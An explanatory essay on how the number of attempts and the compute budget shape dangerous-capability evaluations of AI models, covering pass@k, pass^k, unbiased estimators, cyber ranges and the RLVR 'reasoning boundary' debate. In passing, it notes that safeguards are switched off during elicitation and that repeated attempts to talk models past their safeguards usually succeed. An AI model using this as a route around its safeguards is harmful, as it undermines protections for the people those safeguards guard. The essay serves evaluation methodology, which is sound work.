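# Attempt budgets and search compute in dangerous capability evaluations

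## Why the number of tries changes what an evaluation shows

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone with modest training make a chemical weapon. The evaluator gives the model a task that stands in for the harmful act and records whether it succeeds. Cyberattacks are the easiest to test because the whole task happens on computers and software can usually check the outcome.

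Developers run these tests on their own models before release. Governments also run them, notably through the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some private firms test other companies' models. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports how an OpenAI model performed against real software and hardware with no planted flaws.

Companies base large decisions on evaluation results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares twelve companies' policies and describes a design they share. Under this design, a company names a capability threshold in advance, and if a model reaches it, the company tightens security, restricts use, or halts deployment. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of that industry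 body has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

OpenAI recently applied such a threshold to one of its models. In August 2026 it announced that, based on preliminary evaluations, it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had the level of cyber capability it calls Critical. It released the model on September 3, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did reach that level and that the company strengthened its protections accordingly. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a high-level goal. The definition says what a model "can" do without setting a number of attempts, so it leaves open whether one success in a thousand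 tries would count.

### What goes into a test

One example is The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes it as about 20 machines on four subnetworks, with a chain of 32 steps from the first foothold to the final objective. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the chain.

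A model on its own is a program that reads text and continues it. It processes text in tokens, which are pieces often about the length of a short word, and evaluators measure its work by the number of tokens it reads and writes. It needs a scaffold to attack a network. The scaffold is the software that runs the model's commands, returns the results to it, and manages its instructions and memory. A model and scaffold that run in a loop and choose their own next step make up an agent. An attempt, or run, is one execution of the agent on a task, from a fresh start until it succeeds, gives up or reaches a cut-off.

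Evaluators choose when to cut off a run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, explains that they cap steps, tokens, time or money to keep tests affordable and comparable. This approach assumes that a larger budget would not change the result much. That was roughly true for years, because models lost track of the task and stalled. AISI and Irregular found that the assumption began to fail for cyber tasks with the models of November 2025.

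Whoever is searching also needs a verifier, which is any way to tell success from failure, such as a test suite, an exploit that visibly works, or an expert who reads the answer. Many cyber tasks hide a secret string, the "flag", inside the target, and an agent that produces the string has almost certainly got in. Checking a recipe for a pathogen that reliably requires laboratory work.

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's best performance on a task. It includes rewording the instructions, having the model reason more before it answers, and switching off safeguards that would make it refuse. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that poor elicitation can lead evaluators to badly misestimate what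 a model can do. The guide adds that elicitation should bring out the level of capability relevant to what the evaluator wants to measure, which need not be the model's upper limit.

The relevant number of tries depends on the threat model, which states who would attack, by what means, and against what target. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the harmful outcome to a gate and the attacker's money, skill, staff and access to a ladder with some rungs already in place. The evaluation should then measure how many rungs the model adds. In this picture, the number of tries an attacker can afford is one of the existing rungs. A lone hobbyist might pay for a handful of long runs, while a state agency might pay for many thousands.

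How much retries help also depends on the target. The Last Ones has no active defenders and does not penalize an agent for actions that would set off an alarm, so a failed attempt only uses up tokens. On a guarded network, one clumsy failure could alert the defenders and ruin every later attempt. But a criminal who does not care whose network he enters can target a different company each time, so he still loses little when an attempt fails.

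### Three ways to spend search compute

Search compute is all the computation used at test time for longer attempts, more attempts, and choosing among results. The simplest way to use it is to let a single attempt run longer, which AISI's *More compute, more capability* calls serial compute. The agent keeps what it has already found and has time to notice and correct mistakes. But long runs exceed the amount of text a model can hold at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the model replace older parts of its record with a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. Attempts on their main tests could then run for 5 to 30 million tokens.

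Parallel compute lets a model make several independent attempts from scratch, and the evaluator counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds. Whether this beats one long run depends on the task. Suppose the evaluator has 100 million tokens for The Last Ones. No model that AISI tested could complete the range on a budget below 30 million, so for those models ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would all have failed, while one attempt of 100 million could have succeeded. By contrast, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget helped most on questions that need no persistent environment, presumably because a fresh start can escape a wrong idea that a long run would keep developing.

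The remaining way is to use information about the results, either by producing several and submitting the one selected by some rule (best-of-n) or by telling the model how its last try went before it tries again. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions within one attempt and compared two versions. In one, the model was told after each submission whether it was correct, and in the other it got only the message "Your answer has been saved". A model told that its answer is wrong can rule that answer out even if it has no ability to judge answers itself. This feedback is reasonable for an exploit, since an attacker could see from the target machine whether it worked, but a real user with an open-ended expert question would often have nobody to ask.

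In practice, evaluators mix these forms, for example by running ten long attempts, each with feedback. The forms still need separate names because "solved" can mean that the model worked through a problem at length, that it got lucky in one of many attempts, or that something outside the model picked out the right answer.

### A model that succeeds one time in a hundred

If a model completes a certain attack in 1% of attempts, a single attempt fails with probability 0.99. If the attempts are also independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance of the next, then *n* attempts all fail with probability 0.99ⁿ. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is therefore 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

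| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 299 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

Two evaluators can test the same model and accurately report different results because they ran different numbers of attempts. One who runs ten will most likely see only failures and report that the model did not complete the attack, while one who runs 299 has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success and reporting that it did.

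The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that 1% is the model's success rate on this particular task. If a model instead averages 1% across a hundred tasks because it always solves one and never solves the other ninety-nine, retries don't improve its score. A model that solves each task 1% of the time has the same average, so the average alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

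Real evaluations often fall in the part of the table where the number of attempts can determine whether a success appears at all. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on The Last Ones in July 2026, it completed the range in one of ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. The most capable models in earlier tests had completed it in six and seven of ten. From the single success, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 is capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended company systems when somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. That seems a reasonable use of "capable", but the conclusion depends on there having been ten attempts. In tests that AISI reported in April 2026, several models had only five runs at the full 100 million tokens. A model with a 10% chance of success on each run would fail all five 59% of the time.

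This problem mostly goes away when a model succeeds nearly every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, both models solved it in every completed run, including 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, and its result is harder to interpret, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would usually produce the same row of failures as a model with no chance.

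### Two opposite errors

A small token budget hides what an attacker could achieve with a larger one. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which is enough to cross a risk threshold. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models on two simulated networks, found that going from 10 to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. If success is still rising when the evaluator stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the model would do with a larger budget.

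An unlimited budget leads to the opposite error of crediting the model for luck or for the evaluator's own search. For example, a program that types random four-digit codes into a lock has a 95% chance of opening it within about 30,000 guesses, even though the program contains no knowledge of locks. Its success comes mostly from the number of guesses, and otherwise from the lock showing when a code is right.

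No evaluator would mistake that program for a locksmith, but milder versions of the same mistake are easy to make. In the version of their experiment without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues credited an attempt if any of its submissions was correct, even though the model never learned which one. When they counted only the first or the last submission, which they consider arguably closer to real use, solve rates fell on most of their benchmarks, so part of the higher score had come from the evaluator's ability to pick out the correct answer. On a set of medical questions, models would reach a good answer and then move away from it.

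Similarly, an evaluator who tries many prompts on the same tasks and reports the best result adds the gains from their own search to the model's score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists tuning and reporting on the same data among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and advises keeping a separate set of tasks for the final result.

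Requiring a model to solve a task more than once is a partial defence against luck. In part of their analysis, McFadyen and colleagues treated a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of its independent attempts solved it. This works well with five attempts, because a model with a 1% success rate would pass about once in a thousand times. But the rule's effectiveness also depends on the attempt budget, and with 299 attempts the same model would pass about 80% of the time.

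Whether an evaluation should count successes that owe something to luck and repeated tries depends on the question it is meant to answer. If the question is what somebody could do with this model and a great deal of money, they should count, because a company whose network is breached on the 240th attempt has still been breached. If the question is whether a new model is more skilled than the last one, or what it would do in one ordinary session, counting them is misleading. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains that a measured harm rate reflects the model as well as how the evaluator elicited the behaviour, how they sampled and scored the answers, and which attacker they had in mind. Changing any of those choices can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

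## Success rates over one attempt and over many

The single-attempt success rate, *p*, is the probability that one attempt at a given task succeeds with a fixed model, scaffold, instructions, token budget and target. These must be fixed because the measured rate changes with the set-up. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly treats an attempt as one try by a fixed configuration of agent, software and environment.

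As with the model that succeeds 1% of the time, *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. They all succeed with probability *p*ᵏ. A benchmark contains many tasks, each with its own *p*, so evaluators average over the tasks:

pass@k = the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = the average of *p*ᵏ

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that every attempt succeeds. The two are equal at *k* = 1 but diverge quickly as *k* grows. For example, a task with *p* = 0.9 has a pass@5 of 99.999% and a pass^5 of 59%.

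Pass@k comes from code generation. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, adopted it from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues to test Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote Python functions. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written problems with one sample per problem, and 70.2% with 100 samples per problem, where one correct sample was enough. This was a sensible way to score code, since a programmer with a set of tests can discard the samples that fail.

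*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k trials of a task. It tests agents on shop and airline requests, such as refunds, where the same kind of request comes in repeatedly and the agent should get it right each time. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in a single trial, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

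Pass@k seems the natural metric for misuse, because an attacker often needs only one success. It also determines the defender's pass^k, the chance that the safeguard holds on all k attempts. In *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards usually failed on a single try but almost always succeeded when repeated. A safeguard that has a 99% chance of holding on each attempt survives 100 independent attempts only 37% of the time.

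### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

An evaluator estimates *p* by running *n* attempts at a task and counting the successes, *c*. The most obvious way to estimate pass@k is to run exactly *k* attempts and note whether any succeeded. This estimate is right on average but noisy, because each task contributes either 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues instead ran 200 attempts per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for *k* up to 100.

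To see how, imagine writing the *n* results on cards and dealing a hand of *k* cards without putting any back. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of different hands of *k* cards from *n*. There are *n* − *c* failures, so C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of the hands contain nothing but failures. The share of hands with at least one success is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

and this is the estimate of pass@k for the task. It is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated experiments. Any particular hand, if the evaluator picks it before seeing the results, is just *k* independent attempts, so it contains only failures with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. That holds for every possible hand, so the expected share of all-failure hands is also (1 − *p*)ᵏ, whatever *n* is.

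Suppose five attempts produce one success, and the evaluator wants to estimate pass@2, the probability that at least one of two attempts succeeds. Six of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. Putting the observed success rate of 1/5 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)² gives a lower figure, 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. It is lower because squaring 0.8 allows the same failed attempt to be drawn twice, whereas a real second attempt would be a new one.

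The smallest possible example shows that the shortcut is wrong on average, not just in this case. Suppose *p* is 0.5, so the true pass@2 is 0.75, and the evaluator runs two attempts.

| Successes in two attempts | Probability | Estimate from hands of cards | Estimate from *c*/*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.625 |

The shortcut gives too low an estimate on average because (1 − *x*)ᵏ curves upwards. If *c*/*n* is below the true rate, the estimated chance that all *k* attempts fail rises by more than it would fall if *c*/*n* were equally far above. Chen and colleagues found that some underestimation remains even when the number of attempts is more than five times *k*. An evaluator who uses the shortcut can therefore raise a model's estimated success rate simply by running more attempts.

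For pass^k, the error goes the other way, and the shortcut (*c*/*n*)ᵏ makes an agent look more reliable than it is. The unbiased estimate is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of sets of *k* attempts that contain only successes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which gave agents 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, sets out both formulas. If an agent solves a task in 18 of 20 attempts, the shortcut puts pass^10 at 35%, while the unbiased estimate is 24%.

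The estimator is unbiased, but its estimates can still be poor. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts on The Last Ones, which gives an estimated pass@5 of 0.5 and a pass@10 of exactly 1. Yet if the true success rate is 10%, another ten attempts would include a success only 65% of the time. The formula also needs at least *k* attempts per task, as Kazdan and colleagues note, so estimating pass@*k* for *k* larger than the number of attempts requires extrapolation.

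### What an average over tasks hides

Suppose model A succeeds half the time on every task, while model B always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| pass@5 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| pass^5 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

An evaluator who publishes only pass@1 has reported these as equally capable, although extra tries help only with A.

Real models fall between the two. If GPT-4o had succeeded 61% of the time on each of the τ-bench shop tasks, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual figure was about 25%, which means that it succeeded reliably on some tasks and failed most of the time on others. Similarly, if Codex had solved every problem 28.8% of the time, it would have solved practically all of them within 100 samples, so its success rates on the 30% that stayed unsolved must have been much lower.

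This also means that readers can't calculate pass@k from a published average. Chen and colleagues show three example problems on which Codex's single-attempt success rates were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Putting their average, 0.36, into the formula for ten attempts gives 99%. Calculating each problem separately gives nearly 100%, 84% and 5%, which average to a pass@10 of 63%. For a given pass@1, equal rates on every task produce the highest possible pass@k and the lowest possible pass^k, so any error from using the average overstates the benefit of retries.

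The simplest remedy is to publish *n* and *c* for every task. Failing that, it helps to summarize how success rates vary across tasks, for example with Cover@τ, the share of tasks with a single-attempt success rate of at least τ.

### When attempts are not independent

The discussion so far has assumed that attempts are independent and have the same probability of success, *p*. In τ-bench this is nearly true by design. Yao and colleagues kept the instructions and the database the same for every trial of a task, so only the random sampling of the agent's and the simulated customer's messages varied. But the resulting *p* applies to that exact wording, and another wording of the same request may have a different *p*.

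Suppose that a model misreads a task and always fails under half of all reasonable wordings, and succeeds 20% of the time under the other half. The average success rate across wordings is 10%. An attacker who rewords the request for each of ten attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success, compared with 45% for an attacker who picks one wording at random and repeats it ten times. An evaluator who tests a single wording many times will get a very stable estimate of either 0% or 20%, depending on the wording.

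The machine an agent runs on can also cause repeated attempts to fail for the same hidden reason. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that changing the computing resources given to the agent's environment moved scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of coding agents, by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the least and the most resources. If the environment has too little memory, ten attempts can all fail because of it, and an eleventh attempt there won't reveal the cause.

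If a service caches its answer and returns it for every identical request, ten attempts amount to one. A low temperature has a similar but milder effect. Temperature controls how readily a model departs from its most likely next token, so attempts at a low temperature resemble each other. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps only when there are many attempts. If pass@1 and pass@100 are each measured at their best temperature, they describe different set-ups and can't both be calculated from the same *p*.

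*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that both unbiased estimators require the evaluator to reset the environment between trials and the trials to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. An agent that creates or locks an account on the target in its first attempt changes the task for its second. A scaffold that saves notes from one attempt to the next also changes the task. The success rate then rises or falls over the attempts, and *c*/*n* averages different rates.

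Resetting everything between attempts simplifies the statistics but may not be realistic. A real attacker would keep a password stolen in the last attempt, and a guarded network might be on alert by then. If the threat model includes either of these, it makes more sense to measure the success rate of the whole sequence directly than to calculate it from attempts treated as independent.

An evaluator can check for some of these problems. If later attempts succeed more often than early ones, something is carrying over between attempts. If success rates differ by more than chance allows between batches run with different wordings or on different machines, the attempts within a batch share a cause. With *p* = 0.5, most batches of ten should contain between three and seven successes, so one batch with no successes and another with ten would be a clear warning. An evaluator can't detect a shared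 cause from a single batch, however large it is.

### What counts as one attempt

In a Codex attempt, the model wrote a single function from top to bottom and couldn't run it. Agents act over many turns and adapt to intermediate results, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists among the reasons they are harder to evaluate. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has 105 software tasks, and one attempt at a task is a whole working session. The agent edits the code, runs the program, looks at screenshots and revises until it submits its work or reaches its action limit. Tests that the agent can't see check only the final version, so a success on the "first" attempt may come after any number of failed repairs.

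The rule for counting attempts can change the reported success rate even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. Suppose each cycle of trying and checking works 20% of the time, independently, and the agent can tell when it has succeeded. An evaluator who allows five cycles in one run will report a pass@1 of 67%. Another who restarts the agent after every cycle will report a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@5 of 67%. The experiments by McFadyen and colleagues are an extreme case, with up to 999 submissions in one attempt. It seems best to count the whole run as one attempt and to state separately how many answers the agent could submit and what it learned after each one.

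Evaluators also need a rule for counting runs that break for technical reasons. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on its hardest cyber range, the model completed 11 attempts before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The success rate is 11 out of 11 if the broken run is excluded and 11 out of 12 if it counts as a failure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts system errors as failures, which makes sense for a business that wants to know whether the work will get done. For a dangerous capability, it makes more sense to exclude the broken run and report the exclusion, because an attacker would start again.

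Two evaluators can therefore both report "pass@1" and mean different things by it. Their estimates may also differ greatly in precision, even when they use the same definition. *PythonSaga* (2024) points out that StarCoder's developers, who were evaluating code models, used 200 samples per problem for open models and 20 for models available only through a paid interface. On a problem with *p* = 0.5, the typical error is 3.5 percentage points with 200 samples and 11 with 20.

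Many agent evaluations run each task only once. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software bugs, using three models and two scaffolds. The single-run success rate (pass@1) varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Its standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, where one might expect identical runs. A reported improvement of 2 or 3 points could therefore easily be noise.

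ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on that reasoning benchmark, using a standard scaffold that lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% for the same model and benchmark. A 37-point difference is too large to be luck, so the scaffold, budget, scoring or selection of tasks must have differed, and either figure is hard to interpret without those details.

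### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark published in November, compares single-try and consistent accuracy on questions that are easy for people. It tested 18 models on 544 prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related variants. A family passes under family pass@4 if the model succeeds at least once, while family pass^4 requires consistent success across repeated tries and variants.

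The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their family pass@4 was 100%, meaning they got at least one answer right in every family. Their family pass^4 averaged only 85.8%, because an error rate of 2% to 4% per answer led to at least one wrong answer in about one family in seven. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon.

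The choice of measure matters even more for models lower in the table. Among 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, family pass@4 ranged from 98.5% to 100%, making the small, fast models almost indistinguishable from the best ones, while family pass^4 ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

These figures don't measure the error rate on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. They also left out agent tasks so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools. The gap between the two measures is still informative because every model faced the same questions. More reasoning doesn't reliably close the gap, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped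 much less than it did on text.

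## Whether rare success counts as capability

The small models on Humanity's First Exam got some questions right only some of the time. Whether they "can" answer those questions depends on what it means to have a capability, which evaluators seldom explain. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, warns that nobody can tell what a higher score means until the evaluator explains how performance relates to the underlying ability.

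### Two accounts of capability

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites an account from philosophical work on human abilities, according to which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Philosophers call this a conditional analysis. On this account, a model that refuses to write malware hasn't tried, so its refusals aren't evidence that it can't write malware.

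On this analysis, a model tries to do a task if the task best explains its output, whether or not the model has intentions. An evaluator can test this by changing the question. If a model answers 42 to "17 + 25" because it is adding, it should answer 43 when the 17 becomes 18, and still answer 42 when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model told to answer 42 to everything would get the original question right by coincidence and would still answer 42 after the numbers changed.

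The analysis also distinguishes competence, which is what a system is able to do, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. A clumsy prompt can lower a model's score without changing its competence. The test is therefore whether any prompt, scaffold and sampling method exists under which the model reliably succeeds when it tries. The evaluator may look for the best conditions, but one success under those conditions isn't enough. For engineering reasons, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly treats a capability as a consistent pattern over groups of similar test items, which no single result can establish.

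On the rival account, all that matters is whether the system can succeed within a budget that somebody could afford. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, defines a capability as the targets a system can reach within set limits on its work and on the information it receives. For a system whose results vary by chance, he defines a "reliable work budget" as the smallest amount of work at which the probability of success reaches a required level. Suppose each attempt takes an amount of work *c* and the required level is 90%. A system that succeeds in 10% of attempts needs a budget of 22*c*, and one that succeeds in 40% needs 5*c*, so both have the capability within a budget of 22*c* but only the second has it within 10*c*.

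A typist who hits letter keys at random shows where these accounts differ. The chance of producing a given 20-letter sentence is about 1 in 2 × 10²⁸ per try, so at a billion tries a second it would take some 600 billion years on average. On the budget account, the typist can be said to lack this capability because nobody has that budget. But a given three-letter word takes only about 17,600 tries on average, which a computer can make in an instant, so the budget account implies that random typing can produce "cat". On the conditional analysis, the typist lacks the capability in both cases, because the keys would have been the same whatever text somebody had asked for.

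A searcher who tries every code on a four-digit lock is harder to dismiss. One guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, but the whole search is certain to succeed if the lock allows it, and it stops when the lock opens. If the search counts as one attempt, it is reliable and plainly directed at opening the lock, so on both accounts the searcher can open it. But the searcher lacks general skill with locks. Each extra digit multiplies the searcher's work by ten, while a locksmith who picks the mechanism might hardly notice. Sunehag gives a similar example of a program that finds a hidden string of bits by testing every candidate. Each bit of the answer supplied in advance halves the search. He calls success through large amounts of work "grind", and a system's performance across different work budgets its "grasp".

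A chemist whose synthesis works 2% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 tries and a 95% chance in 149. She is unreliable on any one try, but her successes aren't coincidences. She follows a route chosen for this compound and would follow a different one for another, and a layman mixing reagents at random would succeed far less often. Most people would probably say that she can make the compound but wastes a lot of material.

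"Luck" can mean that success is rare, or that success has nothing to do with what a person or system knows about the task. The chemist is lucky only in the first sense. Her success rate alone can't show that her successes depend on her knowledge, because someone guessing blindly among fifty options also succeeds, on average, once in fifty tries.

### The argument that many samples reveal a boundary

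Researchers ran into this problem when they studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to correct ones. This greatly improves scores in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more likely to find solutions they could already produce occasionally.

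To settle that, researchers needed a measure of everything a model can solve, however rarely, and several chose pass@k at a large *k*. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A model can solve a problem if each attempt has a chance of producing a correct solution that is large enough to matter.
2. If *k* is large, the model will almost certainly solve such a problem at least once in *k* attempts, and will almost never solve any other problem.
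3. A correct answer shows that the model found a correct solution.
4. Therefore pass@k at large *k* is the share of problems that the model can solve, which is its "reasoning boundary".
5. At large *k*, models have a higher pass@k before RLVR than after it.
6. Therefore RLVR doesn't widen the boundary, and may narrow it.

The argument starts from the budget account, so anyone who thinks capability requires reliability can reject it. Even on the budget account, the step about large *k* requires problems to fall into two groups with few in between. If a problem has a single-attempt success rate of 5%, 128 attempts will include a success 99.9% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, 128 attempts include a success only 12% of the time, and 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. If many problems have rates like that, the boundary moves whenever the evaluator changes *k*. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*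 (2025) provides some evidence that this isn't a serious difficulty in practice. It reports that once the number of samples is large enough, additional samples rarely solve anything new.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models do better at large *k* before RLVR. Yue and colleagues compared RLVR-trained models with the models they were trained from. In mathematics, these starting models were mainly base models, which have only been trained to predict text. They used Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B. Further experiments covered programming and questions about images. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, without worked examples, and the same sampling settings. Yue and colleagues drew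 128 samples per problem on sets such as GSM8K, which contains school mathematics, and 1,024 on the competition sets AMC23 and AIME24. They calculated pass@k with the unbiased estimator.

The trained models did better with one sample per problem (*k* = 1), but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at *k* = 128. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

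In another experiment they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on these and on 821 others as the training went on:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
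| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@256 falls steadily, though by much less than pass@1 rises. The crossover is also less consistent than their summary suggests. They trained the same model with six algorithms, and all six versions scored slightly higher than the base model on the 500 problems in MATH500 at *k* = 256. The trained versions scored 96.4% to 97.4% against the base model's 96.2%, a lead of one to six problems. With scores so close to 100%, MATH500 could hardly have shown a large difference in either direction.

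Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. For the two AIME24 problems they examined, these solutions resembled the ones the base model was already most likely to write. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@k at every *k* they plotted. So pass@k can detect an improvement even at large *k*.

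Guessing could spoil the comparison. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 tries. The researchers therefore read the models' reasoning by hand, concentrating on problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. The trained model did so on 23 of 25. On AIME24, the researchers first discarded 12 of the 30 problems as too easy to guess, because the model occasionally got them right when it answered without reasoning. Among the remaining hard problems, the base model reasoned correctly at least once on 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model on 4 of 6.

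The curves crossed in the same way in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large *k*, even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, but 128 and 1,024 are far too small for that.

These checks are small, but they show that the base models weren't only guessing. They don't show how many of the correct answers were guesses, because a problem passed the check if just one of hundreds of attempts contained a sound derivation.

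### When only a few answers are possible

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, showed that pass@k can fail badly on other tasks. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability problems from OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems. The correct answers in the test set took only 30 different values. With 2¹³ (8,192) samples per problem, the model without RLVR reached a pass@k of 1, which on the boundary argument would mean that it could solve every problem. But someone guessing at random among the 30 values, without reading the question, would have a 97% chance of being right at least once in 100 tries, and would be right about 273 times in 8,192.

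If *p* is above zero, (1 − *p*)ᵏ shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, so pass@k tends to 1. Having few possible answers only makes this happen faster. In the limit, every model with some chance on every problem has the same boundary, and so does the random typist. However, many evaluators, including Yue and colleagues, exclude the least likely tokens at each step, which makes some answers impossible. Pass@k may then level off below 1, at a value that depends partly on the sampling settings.

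Dragoi and colleagues proposed using Cover@τ instead, so that a task counts only if the model solves it often enough. A person guessing evenly among 30 values succeeds 3.3% of the time on every problem, so their Cover@τ is 100% up to τ = 0.033 and zero above it. On a version of the probability problems that differed from the training problems, the untrained model was ahead of the RLVR models for τ below 0.01, but its coverage had dropped sharply by τ = 0.025. Averaged over five OMEGA tasks, the untrained model also did much worse than models trained with GRPO, a standard RLVR algorithm, or with KL-Cov, a variant that tries to keep the outputs varied:

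| | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

The required reliability, τ, can also change which training method scores highest. On an integration task from another collection, Reasoning Gym, GRPO came first at τ = 0.2 with 66.0%, ahead of KL-Cov's 62.0%. At τ = 0.8, KL-Cov led with 56.3% to GRPO's 48.7%.

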